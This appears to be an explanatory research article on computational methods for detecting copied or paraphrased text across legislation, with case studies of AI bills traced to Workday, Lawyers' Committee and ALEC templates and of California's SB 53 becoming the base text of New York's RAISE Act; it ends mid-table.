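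The gap between the methods was smaller in another test, which used 1,091 pairs of sections already coded by hand for the Affordable Care Act study. RoBERTa's accuracy was 52.4 percent and Smith-Waterman's was 42.8 percent, but their scores correlated almost equally well with the human codes (0.58 for both). Smith-Waterman often chose the wrong category but still ranked the pairs in roughly the right order, so someone who plans to read the top matches anyway loses little by using it.

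To score whole bills, the paper takes each subsection of one bill and finds the highest class it gets against any subsection of the other, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for identical. It adds these up, divides by the maximum possible total, repeats this in the other direction, and keeps the larger result. This lets a short bill score high when a much longer one contains its text, which is also why containment suits short texts better than Jaccard. Pairs of bills that no lobbying report had mentioned together averaged 6 out of 100 with RoBERTa and 0.2 with Smith-Waterman, so low RoBERTa scores need more caution.

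The coding rules treat two subsections that differ only in a single number as almost identical, although the paper notes that changing one word can create a different policy, as with "tax credit" and "tax exemption". A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly could still miss a changed threshold. The labeled pairs come from federal bills of 2009–10, so the accuracy figures may not hold for state AI bills.

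### Language models as judges

A newer option is to give two passages to a large language model and ask whether one paraphrases the other. The model can also explain the difference, for instance that sentence B covers only large developers or that the "may" version imposes no duty. In 2025, Duan called this use of generative models "still nascent" and considered one version of it unsuitable for large collections, in which a model reads entire documents and lists the parallels.

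Most practical designs therefore use the language model late in the process. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), a paper on applications to use scientific instruments, embeds every proposal and sets a similarity threshold by hand. It suggests passing the pairs above the threshold to a language model, which would summarise their similarities and differences for an expert to check. The highest-scoring pair in its test was a proposal and its revised resubmission. The same sequence could work for bills, but the paper did not test it on them.

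Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built a language-model assistant that can search data on Congress. They demonstrated it by reconstructing an index of legislative gridlock, but their advice to give the model small tasks, one item at a time, also applies to matching texts. A model that judges matches should receive one pair of passages at a time and quote the words behind its verdict, so that a reader can check them.

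*U.S. State Guidance* gives one measure of how far to trust such verdicts. Two of its authors coded 36 guidance documents by topic, then asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to check the results. The model questioned 145 of 1,080 entries. After reviewing each one, the authors agreed with the model on 60, or 41.4 percent. Most of its objections were wrong, but it also caught errors that both coders had missed. The task was to decide whether a document covers a topic, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a model would judge paraphrase.

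### Choosing a method

The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Copied clause | Paraphrase | Reordered sections | Translation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | Good if edits are few | Poor | Good | Fails | Very low |
| Cosine of word counts | Poor in a long bill | Fair if key terms survive | Good | Fails | Very low |
| Smith-Waterman | Very good | Poor | Good if it reports several passages | Fails | High |
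| Fuzzy sentence matching | Good | Poor | Good | Fails | Moderate |
| Sentence embeddings | Good, but blind to small changes | Good | Good | Possible with a multilingual network | Moderate |
| Trained classifier | Very good | Fair to good | Good | Needs training in each language | High, including labelling |
| Language model as judge | Good | Good, but needs checking | Good | Possible | Highest per pair |

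Tolerating more differences in wording also weakens the evidence, because two drafters working on the same problem may well reach the same idea separately and phrase it in similar ways. A match that only an embedding or a language model can detect is therefore weaker evidence that one text drew on the other than a copied passage is, even when the two passages are in fact similar.

A researcher can find which of several thousand documents contain a particular definition by searching for shared runs of three to five words, ranking the results by containment, and aligning the best candidates. Fuzzy sentence matching is a fast way to test whether a bill copied a template, and Smith-Waterman shows the edits more exactly. Diplomats may have rewritten every sentence of a summit declaration, so embeddings can be used to produce a shortlist for a language model and then a person to examine. To compare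 two versions of the same company policy, a researcher needs only an alignment that shows every changed word, not a similarity score.

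## Separating real borrowing from boilerplate and chance

Software that compares thousands of laws returns a long list of similar passages, most of which are boilerplate or coincidences rather than borrowing. Coincidences become almost certain once the number of comparisons is large enough. Wilkerson and colleagues encountered both problems in their study of Congress, and they measured how often their method was wrong.

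### Shared policy ideas in the Affordable Care Act

They looked for "policy ideas", meaning grants of legal authority, or statutory language that specifies what governments, private bodies or citizens can or cannot do. One example is the rule that employers must give nursing mothers break time. They compared bills section by section because, under the drafting rules for federal law, each section should contain, as nearly as possible, a single proposition.

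The bills of the 2009–10 Congress contain 119,704 different sections, which make about 7.2 billion pairs. The team estimated that ordinary plagiarism software would need more than 2,000 hours to compare them all. They therefore used an index of word runs to keep only pairs that shared at least five ten-word runs, not counting very common ones. That left about 1.6 million pairs, in which Smith-Waterman alignment found about 4 million matching passages.

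Three people then sorted 3,400 passages that the final Affordable Care Act shared with other bills into six categories: clear shared ideas, likely shared ideas, different ideas on the same topic, similar ideas on different topics, boilerplate, and junk. Education subsidies for nurses and education subsidies for dentists, for example, counted as different ideas on the same topic. Clear and likely shared ideas together made up the 16 percent mentioned earlier. The labellers agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a passage contained a shared idea.

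A two-stage filter was trained on the labelled passages. In the first stage, a classifier identified boilerplate by its wording. It caught 91.1 percent of the boilerplate, but only 76.5 percent of the passages it discarded were boilerplate. In the second stage, a simple statistical model used only the alignment score, predicting a shared idea whenever the score exceeded 1046. On passages held back for testing, the method found 97.3 percent of the shared ideas, but only 65 percent of its matches were correct.

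The model's overall accuracy of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because only 16 percent of the passages contained a shared idea. Answering "not shared" every time would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

The recall figure also needs care because the team drew its sample from the top half of the alignments. It therefore excludes any shared ideas in the shorter passages below that line or in the billions of pairs that the first step discarded. The cut-off of 1046 is very high for short texts. This version of the algorithm gives two points for each matching character, so a passage needs at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 85 words, to reach it. An exact copy of sentence A from the previous section would score 134.

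Most of the false matches the team reviewed were boilerplate that the classifier had missed. They grouped all the matching passages from that Congress into clusters, read the clusters with 50 or more sections, and tagged the boilerplate. They labelled another 2,000 passages that scored above 1046. The final method kept a match only if it scored above 1046, was not flagged by the improved boilerplate filter, and contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". At least one of those terms appeared in 99.7 percent of the passages with shared ideas in the original sample, but in only 70 percent of the other passages.

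This method found 1,207 matches between the act and bills introduced before the Senate passed it on 24 December 2009. These matches cover 312 of the act's 432 substantive sections. The 65 percent precision figure predates the improved filter, so the final list's precision is probably higher. Even if a third of the matches were false, the number of matched sections would probably fall by less than a third, because each has almost four matches on average and needs only one real one.

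The team also checked its text-matching results against a list of 13 bills that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had named as related to the act. Eight of them appeared in the results. Of the other five, two proposed mortgage subsidies for service members, two came after the act had passed, and one shared no significant content with it. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matched bills, a link to the act that votes could not reveal because every Republican opposed it.

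### Why one cut-off does not suit every subject

The cut-off of 1046 worked for health care but failed when Wilkerson and colleagues extended the search to every law that Congress passed. In trade, members introduce hundreds of bills that each suspend a tariff on one product. Two of these bills may differ only in a couple of characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre, so they score as near-perfect copies even though they propose different policies. Bills on land transfers, building names, commemorative coins, relief for private individuals and spending cause similar problems.

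About 44,000 matches from that Congress scored above 1046. The team kept only matches between the introduced version of a bill and a different bill that later became law, which left 3,860. They then removed the troublesome subjects and the boilerplate, which cut more than a third of those matches and left 2,474.

AI bills cover very different subjects, so one similarity cut-off may not suit them all. A bill that creates an AI task force has to name its members, set a deadline and order a report, so it will use much the same words as any other task force bill. Two bills on frontier models may differ only in the compute threshold, which decides which companies they cover. A researcher could set a separate cut-off for each subject, or raise the algorithm's penalties for mismatches and gaps when comparing formulaic bills.

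### Testing scores against outside evidence

Linder and colleagues compared each of about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 with the 500 bills most similar to it, which produced about 225 million alignments. Each matching word earned three points, and the scoring weights came from earlier work in which experts had labelled reuse in 165 bills. The median alignment scored 18, and only about 0.6 percent scored above 100.

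They also treated boilerplate differently. Instead of training a classifier on labelled examples, they lowered the score of any passage whose vocabulary resembled that of many other matched passages. If $S_{X,Y}$ is the score for bills X and Y, $\mathbf{v}_{X,Y}$ lists the word counts of their matched passage, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ does the same for each of 1,000 randomly chosen matches, the adjusted score is:

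$$S^*_{X,Y}=S_{X,Y}\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos(\mathbf{v}_{X,Y},\mathbf{v}_i)\right)$$

A passage that scores 100 drops to 70 if its average similarity to the random matches is 0.3, but only to 95 if the average is 0.05. This adjustment needs no labelling, and it can treat a passage as partly boilerplate.

Next, they checked the scores against three kinds of evidence, starting with tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists bills on the same policy. They took 1,000 bills from 34 of these tables and tested whether pairs with high scores came from the same table. Above a score of about 100, precision was very high but recall was close to zero. Overall, alignment did only slightly better than the simpler method of comparing word counts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance at all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect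 method, was 0.17 for alignment scores, 0.15 for the cosine similarity of word counts and 0.06 for guessing. Recall was low partly because two bills can appear in the same table without sharing a sentence.

They then compared 1,225 pairs of states with an existing map of which states tend to follow each other's policies, inferred from the 35 years before 2008. Pairs linked on the map had total alignment scores 0.44 standard deviations higher. Finally, they compared the ideology of the sponsors in roughly 90 million pairs of bills. Ideology made almost no difference at the median score, but it was strongly related to text reuse among the highest scores, where bills from sponsors with similar views shared more text.

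All three results suggest that a high score is a good sign of similar policy, but none shows that one bill copied another. *Learning Bill Similarity* has the same limitation. It tested its classifier on 2,718 pairs of bills and found that similarity tended to rise with the number of lobbying reports that mentioned both bills. But a lobbyist may list two bills together only because they cover the same subject.

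### Why rare matches produce many false ones

Precision depends on how rare real matches are, as well as on the method. As noted earlier, comparing all 1,804 AI bills from Pham and colleagues with each other produces about 1,600 false matches if one unrelated pair in a thousand matches by accident. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that 500 of the 1,626,306 pairs really share borrowed text and the method finds 90 percent of them. If N is the number of pairs, T the number of real ones, r the recall and f the false match rate, then:

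$$\text{Precision}=\frac{rT}{rT+f(N-T)}=\frac{450}{450+1{,}626}\approx 22\%$$

Nearly four out of five matches are false. The table compares this with a stricter cut-off and with a search for three model bills:

| Search | Pairs | Real pairs | Recall | False match rate | Real pairs found | False pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bill against every other | 1,626,306 | 500 | 90% | 0.1% | 450 | 1,626 | 22% |
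| Same search, stricter cut-off | 1,626,306 | 500 | 60% | 0.005% | 300 | 81 | 79% |
| Three model bills against all 1,804 | 5,412 | 60 | 90% | 0.1% | 54 | 5 | 91% |

The stricter cut-off removes most of the false pairs but also a third of the real ones the looser search found. The search for model bills does best because real matches are much more common among its pairs.

A precision figure from one study does not apply to another with a different share of real matches. Wilkerson and colleagues reported 65 percent precision on a sample in which 16 percent of the passages were real matches. If only 1 percent had been real, the same recall and false match rate would have given a precision of about 9 percent.

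The example underestimates false matches because it treats them as independent accidents. A single piece of boilerplate can produce far more false pairs than chance does. If 100 bills contain the same stock definition, they create 4,950 matching pairs, and 300 bills create 44,850.

### The definition of artificial intelligence

The most common boilerplate in AI laws is the definition of AI. In the Brown University Center for Technological Responsibility's *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025), 95 percent of 23 bills defined AI or automated decision systems, and 83 percent had definitions highly similar to established ones. If those 19 bills had all followed the same definition, a search for it would have linked 171 of the 253 pairs of bills. Only one bill defined generative or foundation models by a quantity of resources, so a match on such a definition would be much more informative.

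Michael Squires, a journalist who investigated copycat bills for The Arizona Republic, says in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) that similar ideas in different places probably have "a common point of origin". The guide cautions that this origin may be harmless. For example, most opioid bills contain a standardised definition of opioids, and seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states.

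For AI, the common origin is often the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's. In 2019 an OECD expert group adapted concepts from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and described an AI system as "a machine-based system" that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions "for a given set of Objectives". Congress used similar words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a definition that it said was adapted from the OECD's and from an international technical standard. The standard's definition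 begins "an engineered system", and NIST's begins "an engineered or machine-based system".

The OECD later revised its text to cover systems that infer how to produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the same phrase. Here the influence ran both ways, because the OECD had written its revision partly to fit the law that the EU was negotiating. Colorado's AI law and California's AB 2885, both from 2024, also refer to explicit or implicit objectives:

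| Text | Kind of system | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based | A given set |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Machine-based | A given set, "human-defined" |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Engineered or machine-based | A given set |
| OECD, revised | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit |
| Colorado AI law, 2024 | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit |
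| California AB 2885, 2024 | Engineered or machine-based | Explicit or implicit |

The phrase "machine-based system" in a new bill is almost no evidence of who helped write it. A rarer combination of phrases is more informative. A bill with both "engineered or machine-based" and "explicit or implicit objectives" probably descends from California's text or something close to it. But this only identifies the source of the definition, since a drafter can take the standard definition from California and write every duty in the bill from scratch.

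The term "deployer" is a harder case. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, found that Colorado's law, a vetoed Virginia bill and proposals in Vermont and Rhode Island all define a deployer as someone who uses an AI system. The Vermont bill refers to "any person who deploys or uses a high-risk artificial intelligence system", while Rhode Island's refers to "any entity that uses a CAIDS", its abbreviation for a consequential AI decision system. The drafters may have worked from related texts, but "someone who uses the system" is also the obvious way to define the word, and the two passages share few words. This match should count for little unless less predictable provisions match too.

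### Checks before relying on a match

The first step is to label a sample of matches by hand. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart's principle that researchers need to validate automated text methods for each new problem, so a study of AI laws needs labels from AI laws. The sample should include passages from just below the cut-off as well as above it, to show what the search missed. It also has to be large enough, since with 100 labelled matches and a precision of 65 percent, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

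Unrelated laws serve as a control group. If an AI bill seems to have taken its whistleblower clause from an advocacy group's proposal, but the same clause appears in employment or environmental statutes older than the proposal, the match is probably boilerplate. Controls also help estimate the false match rate. If a search finds no matches in n unrelated pairs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, by a standard statistical rule. With 3,000 pairs, that limit is about 0.1 percent, which would still allow some 1,600 false matches in the full comparison of AI bills. These controls will not reveal boilerplate that exists only in AI laws. For that, a researcher needs AI bills that cannot have borrowed from the suspected source, such as bills that predate it.

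Down-weighting common passages also works better with a sample from the field being studied. Among 1,000 random matches from all state legislation, very few would concern AI, so the formula used by Linder and colleagues would hardly lower the score of the OECD definition. A sample of AI bills would lower it much more. But any penalty for common text may hide the most successful lobbying, because a template that 60 bills have copied looks like boilerplate. Dates and subjects help to tell them apart, since boilerplate usually appears across many subjects over many years, while a copied template is more likely to appear suddenly in bills on one subject.

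Researchers should also report results at several cut-offs, because testing only one can miss a difference. Linder and colleagues tested whether Republican bills from different states resemble each other more than Democratic ones do. At a cut-off of 100, about 0.66 percent of Republican pairs and 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs qualified. At 1,000 there was no statistically significant difference, and at 5,000 the Republican share was again higher, about twice the Democratic share.

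Finally, someone has to read every match that supports a claim, along with any older law that both texts might be quoting. A reader can notice that two audit clauses cover different kinds of system, or that two bills both reprint a section of existing law.

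## Comparing AI bills with model legislation

Journalists compared state legislation as a whole with model bills before anyone did so for AI bills. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published the results of a two-year search for bills that legislators had copied from interest groups. A dozen reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills by hand from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews with lobbyists and lawmakers. They described the list as far from complete because many groups keep their models private. Software then compared the model bills with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018.

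The software scored only pairs that shared a subject keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion", and a run of at least six words. The score, out of 100, was based on the length of the longest shared run and the number of shared runs of five or more and ten or more words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher and found at least 10,000. They estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 that scored lower. Neither number would include bills that took a group's idea but reworded it.

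Less professional state legislatures tend to copy more from other states' laws. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They compared the word counts of each new law with those of every earlier state law on the same policy and used the highest cosine similarity as its score. They then related the scores to an index of legislative professionalism, which combines staff, session length and pay. Their model predicts that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, will score 20.7 points lower on a 100-point similarity scale than one in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. With a different index the gap is about 14 points. Staff budgets looked like the main reason, but that result was not statistically significant in a check that relaxed the model's assumptions.

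This study measures borrowing from other states, although interest groups had written model legislation for six of the 12 policies. It also mentions that Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Two drafters are much less likely to make the same error independently than to choose the same sensible words.

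### Three templates and 1,804 bills

Pham and colleagues compared their AI bills with three templates. One was the Workday draft. Another was the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a 30-page text on discrimination by algorithms. The last was ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. These bills met their test of at least ten closely matching sentences:

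| Template | Date of template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Public by March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

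That is 25 matches in 5,412 comparisons. Most are in states with large, well-staffed legislatures, which seems to conflict with the finding about professionalism. But Hansen and colleagues studied laws that passed, while this table covers all introduced bills. New York, Massachusetts and California also introduced the most AI bills, 407 in total.

Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five to one. That is possible, but a drop of four bills is a very small change to explain. Legislators may also have moved to a different template. In the open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP, 2024), a multistate group of lawmakers announced that it would release its own draft model legislation by the start of January 2025. Sponsors who switched to those drafts would have disappeared from the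 Workday count even if press coverage had not influenced them.

The clearest match is the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, S.5152, which senators introduced at the end of September 2024. Pham and colleagues drew a grid with the template's sentences along one side and the bill's along the other, and shaded each cell by how similar the two sentences are. The dark cells form an almost unbroken diagonal, which means that the bill follows the template sentence by sentence in the same order. Shared boilerplate would produce scattered dark cells. The diagonal is therefore much better evidence than a count of matching sentences that the bill was derived from the template, and it agrees with the public record of the bill's origin.

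The diagonal breaks at Title III, "Data Security", which the bill omits. That title limited the personal data that companies could collect and gave people rights to see, correct and delete it. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, it also required developers to get consent before training an algorithm on someone's personal data. Saying only that the bill "copies the template" would leave out this difference, though the consent requirement may be the template's most expensive provision for an AI developer. The comparison does not show why the senators left the title out.

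Pham and colleagues disclose that the ACLU, which co-wrote the study, had endorsed S.5152, as had the Lawyers' Committee. The endorsement can't have changed the counts, because a fixed rule produced them and anyone can inspect the sentence pairs for S.5152 online. It is more relevant to the choice of templates and to the suggestion that opposition reduced the Workday matches, since an ACLU lawyer was among those who criticised the Workday draft in the press.

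The ten-sentence minimum should be easier to reach with a long template than with a short one, although Pham and colleagues describe it as stricter for the longer Lawyers' Committee model. Suppose that every template sentence has a 2 percent chance of resembling some stock sentence in an unrelated bill. An unrelated bill would then almost never reach ten matches with a 50-sentence template, but about 8 percent of unrelated bills would with a 300-sentence template. The real rate must be far lower, because only 12 of the 1,804 bills matched the Lawyers' Committee text, but some of those 12 could still have matched only because the template is long. Reporting the share of each template that a bill contains, alongside the number of sentences, would reveal the problem.

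### Why Connecticut failed the test

*How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, a March 2024 article by Suzanne Smalley in The Record, first made the Workday draft public. Smalley had obtained a copy marked confidential and found language close to its central elements in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. All six were dated between 8 January and 15 February 2024.

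Smalley focused on one line that appeared, with slight changes, in bills in at least six states. It applies the rules only to tools built and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". An employer could therefore use software to screen out applicants and escape the law by saying that a person made the final choice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday defended the line as a way to separate automated decisions from those that an informed human controls and is accountable for.

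Pham and colleagues found matches in five of the same six states. The exception was Connecticut, whose SB 2 fell short of their threshold. They also found a match in Oklahoma's HB 3835, which shows the advantage of using software to check every bill in the corpus, including those in states where no reporter is looking.

The Connecticut result is more awkward, because that state has some of the best evidence of a person who could have carried model language into a bill. State Senator James Maroney told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. At that point, key language in the Connecticut bill matched the template nearly verbatim. Maroney also convened the multistate group of legislators to which a Workday executive presented the company's proposals on 1 March 2024.

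Several things could explain the miss. Maroney said that the bill was still being refined, so amendments may have removed some of the matching sentences from the version in the corpus. If the bill was long, trimming could have deleted others. Or Connecticut may have used only a few of the template's sentences from the start, including the one about the controlling factor. The rule gives that sentence the same weight as one about filing deadlines, so nine copied sentences count as no match even if one of them decides whom the law covers.

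Lowering the minimum to five sentences might recover Connecticut, but it would also admit bills that share only definitions and enforcement clauses with the template. A better solution is to run a second search for the few sentences that matter most and report its results separately. Publishing the bills just below the threshold would also help outsiders check the borderline cases. They cannot easily do so now, because Pham and colleagues give the distribution of matching sentences for each template but name only a few of the bills that passed.

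The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, gives a later and even higher count in *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), which lists "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. The list includes every state on the other two lists, plus Colorado, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia. The union was promoting its own model legislation and listed the Workday bills under the heading of bad legislation, so its list is best used as a set of bills to check. The three counts don't contradict each other, because the reporter looked for central provisions, the study's count was based on a fixed number of sentences, and the union looked for bills to oppose.

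The table also leaves unclear who carried the wording into the bills. A Workday spokesperson told The Record that the company had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet those two states account for four of the nine Workday matches. Both can be accurate, because legislators who borrow from each other can spread a company's wording to states where the company has not lobbied. Washington State Representative Clyde Shavers said that he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and that he had also spoken to a California legislator who had introduced a bill with Workday's support.

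In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill in a press release that quoted Workday's Chandler Morse, who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". This establishes that Workday helped develop the bill, but not which sentences it contributed.

### Bills older than their template

Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee's template, but they probably came before it. Tech Policy Press' *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a policy tracker entry, dates the template's release to 15 December of that year, and few legislatures take up new bills in the second half of December. Unlike the Workday draft, this template shares a documented source with the bills, which can explain the order.

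The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says it created the model by modifying the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA, H.R. 8152), a 2022 federal bill. It also adopted concepts from other proposals, including the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act and California's AB 331. Any 2023 bill that borrowed from the ADPPA could therefore resemble the model even if neither copied the other.

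The model's text shows signs of this origin. It imposes duties on "developers" and "deployers" and never defines "covered entity", the ADPPA's term for the organisations it regulates. Yet the rule on consent refers to a product "provided by the covered entity", and the definition of employee data mentions "a covered entity acting as a prospective employer". The drafters apparently replaced the privacy bill's term throughout but missed these two places. Like the wrong citation in Missouri, these leftovers are good evidence of copying because nobody would write them on purpose.

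Two Massachusetts bills are promising candidates for the 2023 matches. S.25, *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Data Privacy Protection Act* (2023), was filed on 18 January 2023. Its House counterpart, H.83, *An Act to establish the Massachusetts data privacy protection act* (2023), was filed a day later. Both predate the template by almost eleven months. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' fact sheet supporting the bills, *Massachusetts Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2023), they derive from the ADPPA, which a U.S. House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 before it stalled. The trade publication Communications Daily independently describes them the same way in *Mass. Legislators 'Dig In' on Data Privacy* (2023).

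The study found two Massachusetts bills similar to the Lawyers' Committee template. It does not name them, so they could be H.83 and S.25 or two later bills. Adding the ADPPA as a fourth template would help show whether the similarity comes from a common source. If a bill matches the ADPPA better than the Lawyers' Committee template, a common source is more likely. The location of the matching sentences would also help. Bills based on the ADPPA should match mostly in the definitions and in Title III, the privacy title that S.5152 omitted, while bills based on the template should also match its sections on discrimination, audits and the duty of care.

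Pham and colleagues do not mention one possible explanation for the three Workday matches from 2023. A legislator could have filed a bill that year and rewritten it in 2024 with sentences from Workday's template, and the table would still count it under 2023. California's AB 331 may also be one of the matches, since it dates from 2023 and two of the nine Workday matches are Californian. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, later listed AB 331 as an influence on its own template. If AB 331 is a match, it also shares much of its wording with Workday's template, which civil rights lawyers opposed. Only dated drafts could show whether Workday's text came before or after the bill.

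### ALEC and the right to compute

ALEC, a nonprofit founded in 1973, drafts model legislation for state lawmakers. The four bills that match its AI template come from states, including Utah, with no matches to the other two templates. According to AGORA's *Utah SB 149, Chapter 70 (Artificial Intelligence Policy Act)*, Utah legislators proposed the state's AI law on 26 January 2024 and enacted it on 13 March. ALEC completed its template that August. The official text of the law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), and ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* both create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program.

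ALEC's *Kirk Cullimore and Rep. Jefferson Moss Lead the Way* (2024), a tribute to the Utah law's two sponsors, credits the law with inspiring ALEC's model, although the matching names alone could suggest that Utah copied ALEC. If the Utah bill in the table is SB 149, it is the source text and ALEC's template is the target. The matches in Indiana, North Carolina and Texas would then be ambiguous, because their drafters could have worked from either ALEC's version or Utah's.

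ALEC's procedures make this kind of borrowing easy. Legislators who belong to ALEC submit draft models, task forces debate and vote on them, and legislators on its board give final approval, so a member can turn a home-state law into a national model. ALEC posts drafts on its website before the task forces meet and removes those that fail, according to the notice at the top of its draft on data centres, the *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*. A model's wording may therefore have been public well before its official date, and a rejected draft that still reached a legislator may survive only in a web archive.

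The direction of influence is also in question for ALEC's "right to compute" bill. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that supports the idea, explains in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) that the bill makes the government prove a legitimate interest before regulating any form of computation. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) lists it first among its recommended bills. Montana had already enacted a version, SB 212. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) shows that SB 212 began on 24 January 2025 and that the governor signed it on 16 April.

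The two texts have the same opening. The first recital in the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) and in the model that appears in ALEC's *Communications and Technology / Model Policies* is identical for 23 words, from "innovations in computational technology" to "greater prosperity". A recital has little legal force, however, and the operative clauses differ:

| Text | What it protects | Test for restrictions |
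|---|---|---|
| ALEC model | "own and make use of technological tools, including computational resources" | "narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary" |
| Montana law | "privately own or make use of computational resources" | "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" |

The Montana wording is from the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), and the model's is from ALEC's survey of its AI policies. Both tests end with "to fulfill a compelling government interest". That phrase resembles a familiar standard in American constitutional law, so on its own it would be weak evidence of copying, but the recital makes coincidence very unlikely.

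Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* describes the Montana law as nearly identical to ALEC's model legislation, which many readers would take to mean that Montana copied ALEC. But Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation* reports that ALEC modelled its act on the Montana bill. Although a radio station's news page is a weak source, the Utah case makes this account plausible.

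Changes to the Montana bill could be a better test of where ALEC's text came from. The title listed by Montana Free Press requires "shutdowns" of critical infrastructure controlled by AI, while the final act's title requires a "risk management policy" for such facilities. Legislators seem to have softened the provision before passing it. If ALEC's model contains the softened version in Montana's wording, ALEC probably took it from the amended bill. If it contains the shutdown rule, it must come from an earlier text, which could be Montana's first draft or a document that both used.

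New Hampshire's HB 1124 is a 2026 example. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, a letter from ALEC's advocacy affiliate, ALEC Action, states that the bill "builds on the framework" of the ALEC model. The bill protects a right to "own and make use of technological tools, including computational resources", a phrase that appears in the model but not in the operative clause of Montana's act. This favours the model over Montana's act as the immediate source, unless the act uses the phrase elsewhere. The letter is lobbying material, and ALEC benefits from appearing influential, but the bill's wording supports the claim.

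## How California's SB 53 became the base text of New York's RAISE Act

California and New York enacted the first two state laws aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, and most of the text of New York's law now comes from California's. This case can be traced much more fully than the model bills above because both states published dated versions of their bills and reporters found out who had asked for the change.

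California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar aims but began as a separate bill by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces RAISE in the New York Senate |
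| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes an amended version |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposes replacing RAISE with SB 53's text |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs RAISE after agreeing changes with the legislature |
| January 2026 | Lawmakers introduce a bill that contains the changes |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs that bill |
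| 1 January 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

Hochul signed twice because of a New York procedure called chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes to it. The text she signed in December was therefore the legislature's version, and it remained the enacted law for 14 weeks. A copy of the RAISE Act downloaded in February 2026 would have contained almost none of California's wording.

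### The two parents and the amended act

The main comparison needs only three official texts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is RAISE as the legislature passed it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is SB 53 as Newsom signed it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S 8828, repeals the 2025 RAISE text and replaces it.

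| Subject | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | Amended RAISE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 14 terms | 12 terms | 16 terms | 12 copied, 1 kept, 3 new |
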